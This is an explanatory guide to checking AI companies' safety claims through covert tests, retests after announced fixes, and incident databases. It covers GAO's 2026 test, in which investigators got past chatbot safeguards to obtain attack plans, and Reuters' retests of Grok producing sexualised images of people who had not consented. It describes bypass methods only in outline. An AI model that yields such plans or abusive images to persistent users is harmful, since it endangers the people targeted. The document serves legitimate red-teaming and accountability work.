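The most direct way to find out whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is to open an account and send it dangerous requests. In a covert test, the tester does this without telling the company, so it can't give the account special treatment. Journalists, campaign groups and government agencies can all run covert tests, which require neither the company's permission nor its logs. These tests can show a great deal about a model's answers, but much less about whether monitoring caught the tester.

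### Procedure

The tester should make most decisions, including what counts as a failure, before sending the first prompt, because a tester who defines failure afterwards can nearly always find one.

1. Choose the claim. Take one published statement, such as OpenAI's that its models refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence, and write down which result would refute it.
2. Fix the scenarios and a stopping rule. The rule sets both the result that ends a test and the longest time a tester may spend trying. Without a time limit, a patient tester can carry on until the product fails.
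3. Use ordinary accounts. Sign up as any customer would, and note the country, subscription and model version. Open some control accounts at the same time, with the same kind of subscription, and use them just as heavily for harmless conversations.
4. Keep a full record. Save every prompt and response with its time, including refusals and dead ends. Store the record outside the product, since the company may later delete part of the chat.
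5. Have experts judge the output. Give them a written standard, and don't tell them which product the text came from.
6. Watch the account afterwards. Leave it open for a period chosen in advance and record every warning, deletion or suspension.
7. Ask the company for its version. Give it the account names and times, and ask whether its software flagged the conversations, whether a person read them, and what that person decided.

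The last step should come soon after the watching period, because a company that keeps unflagged conversations for only 30 days may have deleted them if the tester waits until publication.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test with most of these steps. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to examine how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an attack with explosives meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It identified ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most used platforms as of April 2026. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, labeled the four A to D, and used only those letters in the published results.

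According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO report, the investigators used individual subscriber accounts under invented identities meant to look like ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free plans and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. Their rule was to end a test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The prompts they had prepared from published research failed on all four platforms, so they continued with prompts of their own.

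GAO ran one test per platform, and each took less than 12 hours to produce an attack plan. All four plans named a method and specific places, and three also suggested when to attack. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past them each time. GAO says the investigators used common techniques, but it did not publish the prompts or the most dangerous parts of the answers.

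GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. FedScoop reported that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The plans also contained mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls around its targets (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Brinsa adds that one platform suggested a date when the chosen venue had no event.

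These mistakes don't overturn the result, because GAO used a modest standard. According to Brinsa, GAO counted a plan as viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the chatbot had supplied. GAO did not claim that an attack would succeed, and it did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

It is harder to say how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The agency ran four tests, one for each chatbot, so nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine. That comparison would have shown how much time the chatbots saved, which anyone writing a safety case would need to know to estimate the added risk.

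### What the testers could see of monitoring

GAO's summary groups denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts together. It records that all four platforms did at least one of these things, but not which did what. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. He adds that GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

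If that is right, the suspension came too late to keep the plan from the tester. Suspending a real attacker could still have been useful if the attacker needed more help later, or if the company had also told the police. The testers could not find out whether anyone had considered a police referral.

Testers can see a refusal within seconds, but they cannot see flags, reviews or referrals. They have to infer these from what happens to the account, and each outcome has several possible explanations.

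| What the tester observes | What may have happened | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company suspends the account | A reviewer confirmed misuse, software acted alone, or the payment details or heavy use looked suspicious | The recorded reason for the decision, with its time |
| Part of the chat disappears | A safeguard removed it, or the storage system failed | A record of the deletion and its cause |
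| Nothing changes | The software missed the conversation, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or the company is quietly investigating | The flag and the review decision, if there were any |

Control accounts can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose a tester sends harmful requests from ten accounts and harmless requests from another ten, all opened in the same week and used equally heavily. If the company suspends five of the harmful accounts and none of the others, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the company reacted to the requests. If it suspends five of each, the suspensions are probably unrelated to misuse. With one account per platform and no controls, even a suspension is weak evidence that monitoring recognised an attack plan.

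The tester can learn more by asking the company how it handled the test accounts. Privacy is not an obstacle, because the tester is the only user and can give permission. The company would have little reason not to say whether and when its software flagged a conversation, and whether a person read it, though it might reasonably withhold the score that triggered the flag. The tester would still be relying on the company's word, but lying would be risky for the company because the tester has a complete copy of the conversation and can compare the times.

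Even a full answer would cover only a few conversations. To measure recall, testers need many known cases and a count of how many the monitoring flagged. Getting that count requires a seeded test run with the company's cooperation.

### Three bad responses in 325

GAO obtained a viable plan from ChatGPT, as it did from the other three chatbots. A figure in OpenAI's letter to GAO seems to contradict this result. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations.

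Both findings can be correct because they measure different things. OpenAI graded each response separately, while GAO looked at what a person would have by the end of the conversation. An attacker may need only a few bad responses. If each response has a 0.9% chance of falling short, independently of the others, a user who receives 30 responses has about a one in four chance of getting at least one bad one, and a user who receives 325 has a 95% chance. A persistent user can keep trying after hundreds of refusals, so the average response is a poor guide to what that user ends up with.

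A conversation can also fail even if every response in it passes. For example, a fraudster might ask for a polite letter in the style of a bank, then a phone script to calm a worried customer, and later a list of nearby retirement homes. A grader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to object, but one who read all three could recognize the fraud.

Whether testers grade single responses or whole conversations has to depend on the claim they are checking. The share of acceptable responses is a fair test of the claim that a model usually refuses harmful requests. To test the claim that safeguards stop people from planning attacks, testers have to grade each conversation as a whole, based on whether the user ended up with something usable.

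FedScoop gives another example of how a breakdown by response can hide a failure. Walsh recalled that an unnamed company had discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. Its representatives said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. These rounded shares add up to the whole, so they don't show a handful of dangerous answers. Walsh said the company was "almost showing off" its safeguards, although GAO had got the information it was after.

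OpenAI's count would be more informative if the company published redacted versions of the three responses and the standard it applied. Readers could then examine whether GAO's plan depended on those three or on the 322 that passed. If the plan depended on the three, OpenAI would need to refuse more consistently. If it depended on the others, OpenAI would also need monitoring that follows a whole conversation.

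The grading standard can change the result as much as the unit does. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, extreme diets and self-harm. They classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, Global News reported. The chatbot typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan. Graders might disagree about whether the warning is enough to pass a response that contains such a plan.

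The campaign group collected 1,200 responses, so it could estimate a rate, which GAO could not do with one test per platform. But the rate applies only to the questions the group chose and to its own definition of "dangerous". The group's figure of over 50% and OpenAI's of under 1% come from different prompts, graders and versions of ChatGPT. Neither is ChatGPT's general failure rate, and it would be a mistake to average them or to take the gap as a sign of improvement.

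### What a single success proves

One bypass is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, so if a company said that nobody could get a viable attack plan from its chatbot, GAO's result would disprove it. Walsh concluded that the companies do not fully control their products, and four successes in four tests are good evidence for that.

But few companies make such an absolute claim. According to Mascaro, Anthropic conceded in its letter to GAO that persistent testers can get harmful answers by lying about why they want them. The disagreement is about how often this happens and how much effort it takes, and a single success is little evidence about either.

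Even if an investigator would succeed on a particular platform in only one attempt out of 20, success on the first attempt would be lucky but not astonishing. GAO's result for any one platform therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot nearly always fails under this kind of pressure or seldom does.

The four tests together are stronger evidence. If the average chance of success across the platforms were 47%, four successes in four tests would happen at most about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The average is therefore probably higher, as long as the investigators' experience on one platform did not help them on the next. This average is the success rate of GAO investigators willing to spend up to 24 working hours on one goal, so it does not measure the share of all conversations that go wrong or the share of would-be attackers who get what they want.

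The result also doesn't show how a real beginner would do. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they were professionals with access to published research, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Hassan said a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. That is plausible for a capable and persistent terrorist, but the test didn't measure whether an average one could do it. To test a claim about beginners, GAO would have to recruit people without relevant training, give them all the same goal, and count how many reached it.

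A failed attempt is even less informative than a success. If testers tried 30 times and never got a usable plan, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A company that cites an unsuccessful outside test as proof of safety should therefore say how many attempts were made, how long they lasted and who made them.

Anthropic also objected to GAO's comparison of the platforms, according to FedScoop. The objection is sound if the comparison is used to rank them. Two platforms faced one scenario, and two faced another that may have been easier. GAO tested each platform once, and its investigators adapted their prompts during the tests, so no two platforms received the same test. Even under identical conditions, a tester would need roughly 40 full runs per platform to reliably tell a success rate of 50% from one of 80%. At up to 12 hours a run, that could take 480 hours per platform.

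GAO did not publish a ranking, and it referred to the companies by letter instead of name, so readers cannot rank them or check any one company's claims. GAO did share its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so a company that received them could publish its own result with the dangerous parts removed.

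### Replies that a new test could check

Mascaro reported that Anthropic told GAO it was taking the finding seriously but could not verify it. To verify such a result, a company has to find the conversations in its logs, so it needs to know which accounts the testers used and when. Providing these details makes it harder for the company to say that it cannot check. The company can then confirm the result, dispute it with evidence, or explain why its records are gone.

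Brinsa reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that the output came from paid accounts in the United States, which have their own moderation policies. The reply limits the result to one kind of account but does not refute it. Those accounts are part of the product, so a claim about Grok's safety covers them unless SpaceXAI says otherwise. Because results may differ between accounts, a tester should record the subscription and country, and repeat the test on other kinds of account before drawing conclusions about the whole service.

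All four companies said that their products had improved since the test, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. GAO ran its tests in the spring, dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, 2026, so readers learned about products that were more than half a year old. The current versions may well be safer, but being newer doesn't guarantee that, and "improved" is too vague to refute. A company could make the claim checkable by naming a measure, such as the hours a skilled tester needs to get a usable plan.

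GAO was right to keep its prompts secret, but without them independent researchers cannot repeat the exact test to check whether the fixes worked. GAO could resolve this conflict by giving the full record to a trusted laboratory, which would rerun the test and publish only the result. Other testers can write their own scenarios and run them before and after an announced change, as Reuters did with Grok.

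Congress may press the companies for more detail. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, told reporters that one of her first hearings would focus on AI risks.

### Risks to testers

GAO works for Congress and loses little if a company closes one of its accounts, but a student or freelance journalist who copies its method risks more. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* pointed out that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards, and that Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, has a rule against misrepresentation. A tester may break a rule like Character.AI's just by inventing a persona. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts, so a researcher who tests ChatGPT could lose the account that holds years of unrelated work.

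The legal risk of covert testing depends on the country and the type of content. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined in terms of finding and correcting security flaws. Getting a chatbot to write an attack plan may not qualify, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

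Possessing the output may itself be an offence. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Parliament specified in 2019 that journalism and academic research can be such an excuse, but a tester might still have to make that case after an arrest. Many countries make it illegal to create sexual images of children, whatever the purpose. Ordinary testers should leave that category to organisations with legal authority to test it.

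If monitoring works, a reviewer may believe that an invented attacker is real and report the account to the police, who would then spend time on a threat that doesn't exist. For this reason, testers should not try to provoke a police referral to check a company's promises about referrals, unless the police have agreed in advance. Before starting any covert test, the tester should get legal advice and leave a dated description of the test with a lawyer or editor. The scenario should also avoid threats against real people.

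### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from punishment if they follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they took care to avoid harm and disclosed their findings responsibly, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

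Protecting accounts is the harder commitment, since a criminal can also claim to be doing research. If a company exempted everyone who made that claim, criminals could use the exemption to get around its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, and that companies could offer suspended researchers a fair appeal.

If vetting requires researchers to register their accounts with the company first, the test is no longer covert, and the company could watch those accounts more closely than others. A university could instead keep a sealed list of the accounts and reveal it only after the test or when the company suspends one. The company would handle the accounts like any others and restore them afterwards. A rule that prevented suspensions altogether would remove one of the few signs of monitoring that an outside tester can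 see.

Governments have adopted only parts of this idea. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from platforms' control over their own services. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children. This would help approved bodies test for one type of content, but it would not help a journalist who tests a chatbot for attack plans.

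In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It protects a tester only if the company being tested has adopted it. Before starting, a tester should check whether the company has made such a commitment and whether it covers invented identities, tests the company did not approve in advance, and harmful answers as well as security flaws.

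## How journalists retest a product after an announced fix

All four companies in GAO's test replied that their products had since improved. When a company says what it changed and on which day, journalists can check the claim without access to logs by retesting the product. They save the company's exact words, list every product and account type those words could cover, send the same requests before and after the fix, try those requests on rival products, and publish the counts with the company's reply.

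The best-documented retests are of Grok's image tools in 2026. Grok's developer, xAI, and the social network X both belonged to Elon Musk's group of companies, and people could use Grok inside X or through a separate app and website. SpaceX took over the group that February, so Grok's developer answered GAO under the name SpaceXAI.

### Millions of images in nine days

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added a button to X that let users edit any picture there, including other people's, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Users soon asked Grok's public account to put women, and some children, in bikinis and sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026)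 that the account produced more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

In its first public response, X said it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Grok was still producing sexualized images on January 6, the day Chan's article appeared. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had started investigating on December 28, but their first technical restrictions came on January 8. From about then, only paying subscribers could get images from the public account. The next day, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate app still made pictures for free. X announced wider restrictions on January 14.

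### What X's words covered

DW reported that X said new technical restrictions stopped "the Grok account from allowing the editing of images of real people" to show them in bikinis or similar clothing, even for paying subscribers. According to Diciu in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*, X also said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through the account and "in Grok in X", but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* later quoted the first promise with "on X globally" added after "the Grok account". X may have edited its post, so a tester should save a dated copy of an announcement the day it appears.

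Five months later, the commissioner's report showed that xAI had described the fix to the regulator in broader terms than X had used with the public. In the table, "deepfake" means a realistic AI-made image of a real person.

| Way to use Grok | Who sees the images | X's public statement of January 14 | What xAI told the commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Everyone who can see the thread | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing | A block on sexualised deepfakes from January 8 |
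| Grok's private tab on X | The user and anyone with a shared link | No such images where they are illegal | The same block from January 14 |
| Separate app and website | The user and anyone with a shared link | No mention | The same block from January 14 |

An image from the separate app therefore can't refute X's public statement, but it can refute what xAI told the commissioner.

The Guardian's reporters tried the app within days of the announcement. Diciu writes that they uploaded photographs of fully clothed, real women and asked for bikinis. Grok went further and made short videos of the women stripping. The reporters could then post the videos on X, with no sign of moderation. X had restricted its own Grok account but left another way for the same pictures to reach the same audience. A tester who checked each product separately, without trying to post the app's output on X, would have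 missed this.

The distinction between Grok on X and Grok's own website and apps also affects what regulators can do. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, points out that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not the separate website and apps. Even within X, the company had some say over whether Grok was treated as part of the service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act had assessed Grok, although she considers it either part of X's service or a related system.

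### Nine reporters and 98 requests

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on February 3, describes a larger test by nine of the agency's reporters. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also gives the full counts.

The reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people pictured in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that they had not consented. Because the subjects were in fact taking part in the test, the reporters could send dozens of abusive requests without abusing anyone. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the results don't show whether Grok would have blocked those.

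Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Reuters asked the companies for comment, waited five days and ran a second round on January 27 and 28, in which Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. By then, Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer sexualised pictures than before.

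Reuters ran both rounds after X's announcement, so it had no rate from before the fix. This problem is common because companies rarely warn reporters that a fix is coming. The second round was still worth running because a company could dismiss the January 14 results by saying the change had not yet reached everyone, an excuse that is much weaker two weeks later.

Including both men and women was also sensible, because a filter can protect one group better than another. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) covered a later test in which Grok's filter apparently protected women better than men.

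Across the two rounds, 24 of the 98 requests were unsuccessful, and Grok called only seven of those inappropriate. For the other 17, it gave no answer, showed a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. Some of these may have been safeguards and others malfunctions. If all 17 were malfunctions, Grok complied with 74 of the 81 requests it properly handled, or 91%, compared with 76% of all 98. Testers should therefore record refusals and errors separately, and resend a request after an error.

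### Did Grok improve between the rounds?

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but both figures are uncertain because there were so few requests. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 70% to 90% for the first round and 53% to 80% for the second. These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

The overlap doesn't settle whether the fall was real, so the difference between the rounds needs its own test. Across both rounds, Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, or 75.5%. If that was the true rate in both, the difference has a standard error of √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)), or about 8.8 percentage points. The observed difference was 14.4 points, or 1.64 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.1).

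These figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of three, so they don't prove that xAI made progress or that nothing changed. To reliably detect a real drop from 82% to 67%, the reporters would have needed roughly 140 requests in each round.

Using the same requests in both rounds would have reduced the number needed. Suppose a tester sends the same 43 requests twice, and six that worked in the first round fail in the second, while none changes the other way. That is also a fall of 14 points, but chance would produce a change this one-sided only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The result is more precise because the tester compares each request with itself, and an easier set of requests in one round can't make the product look worse.

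The intervals above are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if each request were independent. One reporter followed a successful request with several more extreme ones about the same colleague, and Grok kept complying. A chatbot that has complied once in a conversation may be more likely to comply again. Testers can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each request or by counting each conversation once.

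As with the campaigners' test of ChatGPT, these rates apply only to the requests the testers chose, so 82% isn't the share of all Grok's images that were abusive. Ten times as many requests of the same kind would have narrowed the intervals but not removed this limitation.

The rates are still more than enough to test a claim of prevention. xAI told the commissioner that it had extended its block to the private tab and the separate app on January 14. Two weeks later, Grok complied with at least about half of the reporters' requests at the low end of the interval. xAI might answer that bikini pictures are not the "sexualized deepfakes" it meant. Reporters can preempt this reply by asking the company for its definition before the test and applying it to the images afterwards.

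Euronews ran a much smaller test, making one request on January 20, which Grok refused, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. If the true compliance rate was between 67% and 82%, Grok would still refuse a single request 18% to 33% of the time, so the test could easily have gone the other way. Grok also told Euronews that xAI had put blocks in place, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is no evidence that they work.

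### The same requests on rival products

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none of the three produced an image. Reuters didn't report how many requests each received, and 10 refusals would be much weaker evidence than 98.

Such a comparison helps answer a defence that companies often make. In March, xAI argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, NBC News reported. The court ordered that Grok stop generating undressing images. Three competitors had refused the plain requests that Grok accepted, which is good evidence that xAI could have stopped much more of the abuse, though no company can stop all of it.

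Counting only refusals can make a rival product look better than it is. A chatbot that refuses to edit any photograph of a person would get a perfect score in this test, but it couldn't remove a stranger from a holiday picture. A fair comparison would also include harmless edits, such as giving the same colleague a winter coat, and report how many of those each product refused.

Comparisons between products also go out of date. Gemini had a clean record in January, but that result applied only to the version and requests tested that month. In June, the magazine WIRED tried prompts like those it had found on Grok's website on four other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, but Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women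 Months After xAI Pledge*.

### Measuring scale from public posts

Most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders can estimate how often a request works but not how many people make it. Grok's account on X was unusual because it posted its images in public. Several researchers collected these images, though such output is usually available only in the company's logs.

Conger and colleagues got the total number of images from a firm that collects posts on X, ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, and checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, then applied that proportion to the full set of about 4.6 million. For *Grok Unleashed*, the first of AI Forensics' two reports, Bouchaud (2026) had an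 AI model describe another 20,000 images. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
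| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The first two totals work out to roughly 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour. Together with Oh's count, they leave little doubt about the order of magnitude.

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 41% and 65%, since CCDH's sample of 20,000 images makes its share accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The two teams counted different things, and Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. Neither definition depends on consent, so neither total is a count of victims.

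Estimates for rare categories are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes software and reviewers may make in judging age. The model's classifications also need checking. Bouchaud confirmed them by examining 100 images by hand, which supports a figure like 53% only to within about ten percentage points.

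Public posts also allowed a comparison with the period before the fix, which Reuters did not have. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% on January 13 and 14. This is strong evidence that Grok's public account had changed. But the fall was already visible when X announced the fix, so the measures of January 8 account for at least part of it. Those measures had also changed who was using the tool. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the restriction to subscribers and nearly all of them afterwards, so some of the fall could have come from different users making different requests rather than from a better filter.

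Researchers can also check some enforcement this way. CCDH rechecked the sexualised images of children in its sample and found 29% still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X had said that it removed such material. The check shows that X had not removed all of it, but not whether X or the users had deleted the rest.

Collecting public posts also leaves gaps. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit, searched X for one hour on January 7 and found 1,641 requests for Grok to make images. CIR's *Grok'd* warns that limited access to X's data forced the group to search by theme and keyword, which introduces selection bias. CIR's total is about a quarter of Oh's hourly count of images from another day that week, so the search probably missed a lot.

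No comparable total exists for private chats. On January 19, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. That proves Grok could still produce such images, and the group passed suspected images of minors to French regulators. But outsiders need a link to open a private conversation, so users had presumably chosen to share these 2,000, which may be very different from the rest. When the Canadian commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes from the separate app, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one, so it would have had little evidence for any claim about how rare they were.

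### What the companies replied and changed

xAI answered Reuters with the message "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company would say what, if anything, it had changed between the two rounds. Later investigations got more of a response.

In April, NBC News reporters instead searched X for pictures that Grok had made over the previous month, and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women. None of the women were naked or appeared to be minors. Grok was refusing or ignoring many of the requests made in public, and such images seemed much rarer than in January. xAI asked on a Monday to review the findings, and most of the images were gone by Tuesday.

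After publication, X objected that xAI had "extensive safeguards", including "continuous monitoring of public usage" and real-time analysis of attempts at evasion. But the reporters had easily found the images with X's ordinary search, and one of the videos dated from March 12. Either the monitoring missed these posts, or it flagged them and nobody removed them until a journalist called. NBC News could not say what share of misuse the dozens of posts represented, because it didn't know how many similar posts X had already caught. X's reply also covers only "public usage", not the private tab or the app.

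WIRED's investigation in June ended similarly. The magazine reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, some with full nudity. The companies did not answer its questions, but the material soon disappeared. The website hid when users had made each image, so reporters could not tell from a link alone whether an image predated the January restrictions. Some had surfaced on X only days earlier, which is better evidence of recent failure. Reporters should save dated evidence before they ask for comment, except for sexual images of children, which they should report without keeping copies.

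The Canadian investigation gave the fullest account of what changed. In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that the starting total was unclear. If it was CCDH's three million images, 1.5 million would remain. xAI supplied no figures on effectiveness for the separate app.

xAI later reported further changes. It said it had improved the detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, stopped non-paying users from generating images in the app's main image tool, and begun searching social media for material that broke its rules. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed these steps in June but concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. They refused to suspend the image tool in the meantime, and promised quarterly reports with statistics instead.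 If those figures become public, anyone who kept the January requests can send them again and see whether the results agree.

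## Using incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Incident databases collect cases in which AI contributed to harming real people, or nearly did, whereas covert tests and retests show what a chatbot does for someone who means no harm. A checker can search these databases for events that contradict a company's claim, then look for evidence of what the company's monitoring did in each case.

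### Two databases built from public reports

The AI Incident Database is a public archive to which anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document. Its editors group these documents, which they call reports, into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't rule on whether every allegation is true. If a new article or lawsuit concerns an event already in the database, they add it to the existing record.

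Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1836 by late November 2026, according to its *Large language model developers* page. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The database is growing quickly. Atherton counted 109 new records in the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) and 148 in the roundup for May to July (2026). Editors have added about 220 since then.

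The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that relies on software instead of editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. They classify each event first from a summary and then article by article, and the event gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary and categories from three of the articles. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

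The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which has one entry from February, *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), and another from September about 37 lawsuits, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). The AI Incident Database groups 45 reports about the shooting under one record, *Incident 1375* (2026).

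In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, but many involve no harm. Entries dated December 1 include a warning that AI could make asset prices collapse and an announcement of a data centre in orbit. Another entry, classed as an incident, combines a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network with real attacks on Canadian government services. The Canadian attacks apparently also have their own entry that day. Anyone checking a company's claims therefore has to read the entries before counting them.

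### What one entry leaves out

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) is about a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in which a 16-year-old boy injured three girls. The incident date is May 20, 2025, but the editors did not create the record until May 13, 2026. According to the description, a manifesto attributed to the boy claimed that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Police later found hundreds of searches or queries "described as involving AI", on topics such as stabbing, anatomy and hiding evidence.

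The record has 13 reports, from Finnish news outlets, the police, Reuters, an extremism research network and the magazine Mother Jones. Several are early accounts of the attack itself, so not all 13 independently confirm that the attacker used ChatGPT. The record lists the developers as OpenAI and unnamed "AI search technology developers", so a reader can't tell how many of the queries went to ChatGPT.

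Software assigned the risk categories, and it classified both cases badly. It put the stabbing under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and listed the cause as AI and the intent as unintentional, although a court convicted the boy of three attempted murders. It put Tumbler Ridge in a different domain, as a governance failure. MIT, whose categories the software uses, reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but acknowledges that errors are likely to remain. Anyone who searched by risk category for attacks planned with a chatbot could miss both cases.

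The database has no fields for what a company's monitoring did before the harm. Its editors can mention this in the description if a source reveals it, as they did for Tumbler Ridge.

| Question | Pirkkala | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did software flag the conversations? | Not stated | Yes |
| Did a person review them? | Not stated | Yes |
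| Did OpenAI ban the account? | Not stated | Yes |
| Did OpenAI tell the police before the attack? | Not stated | No |

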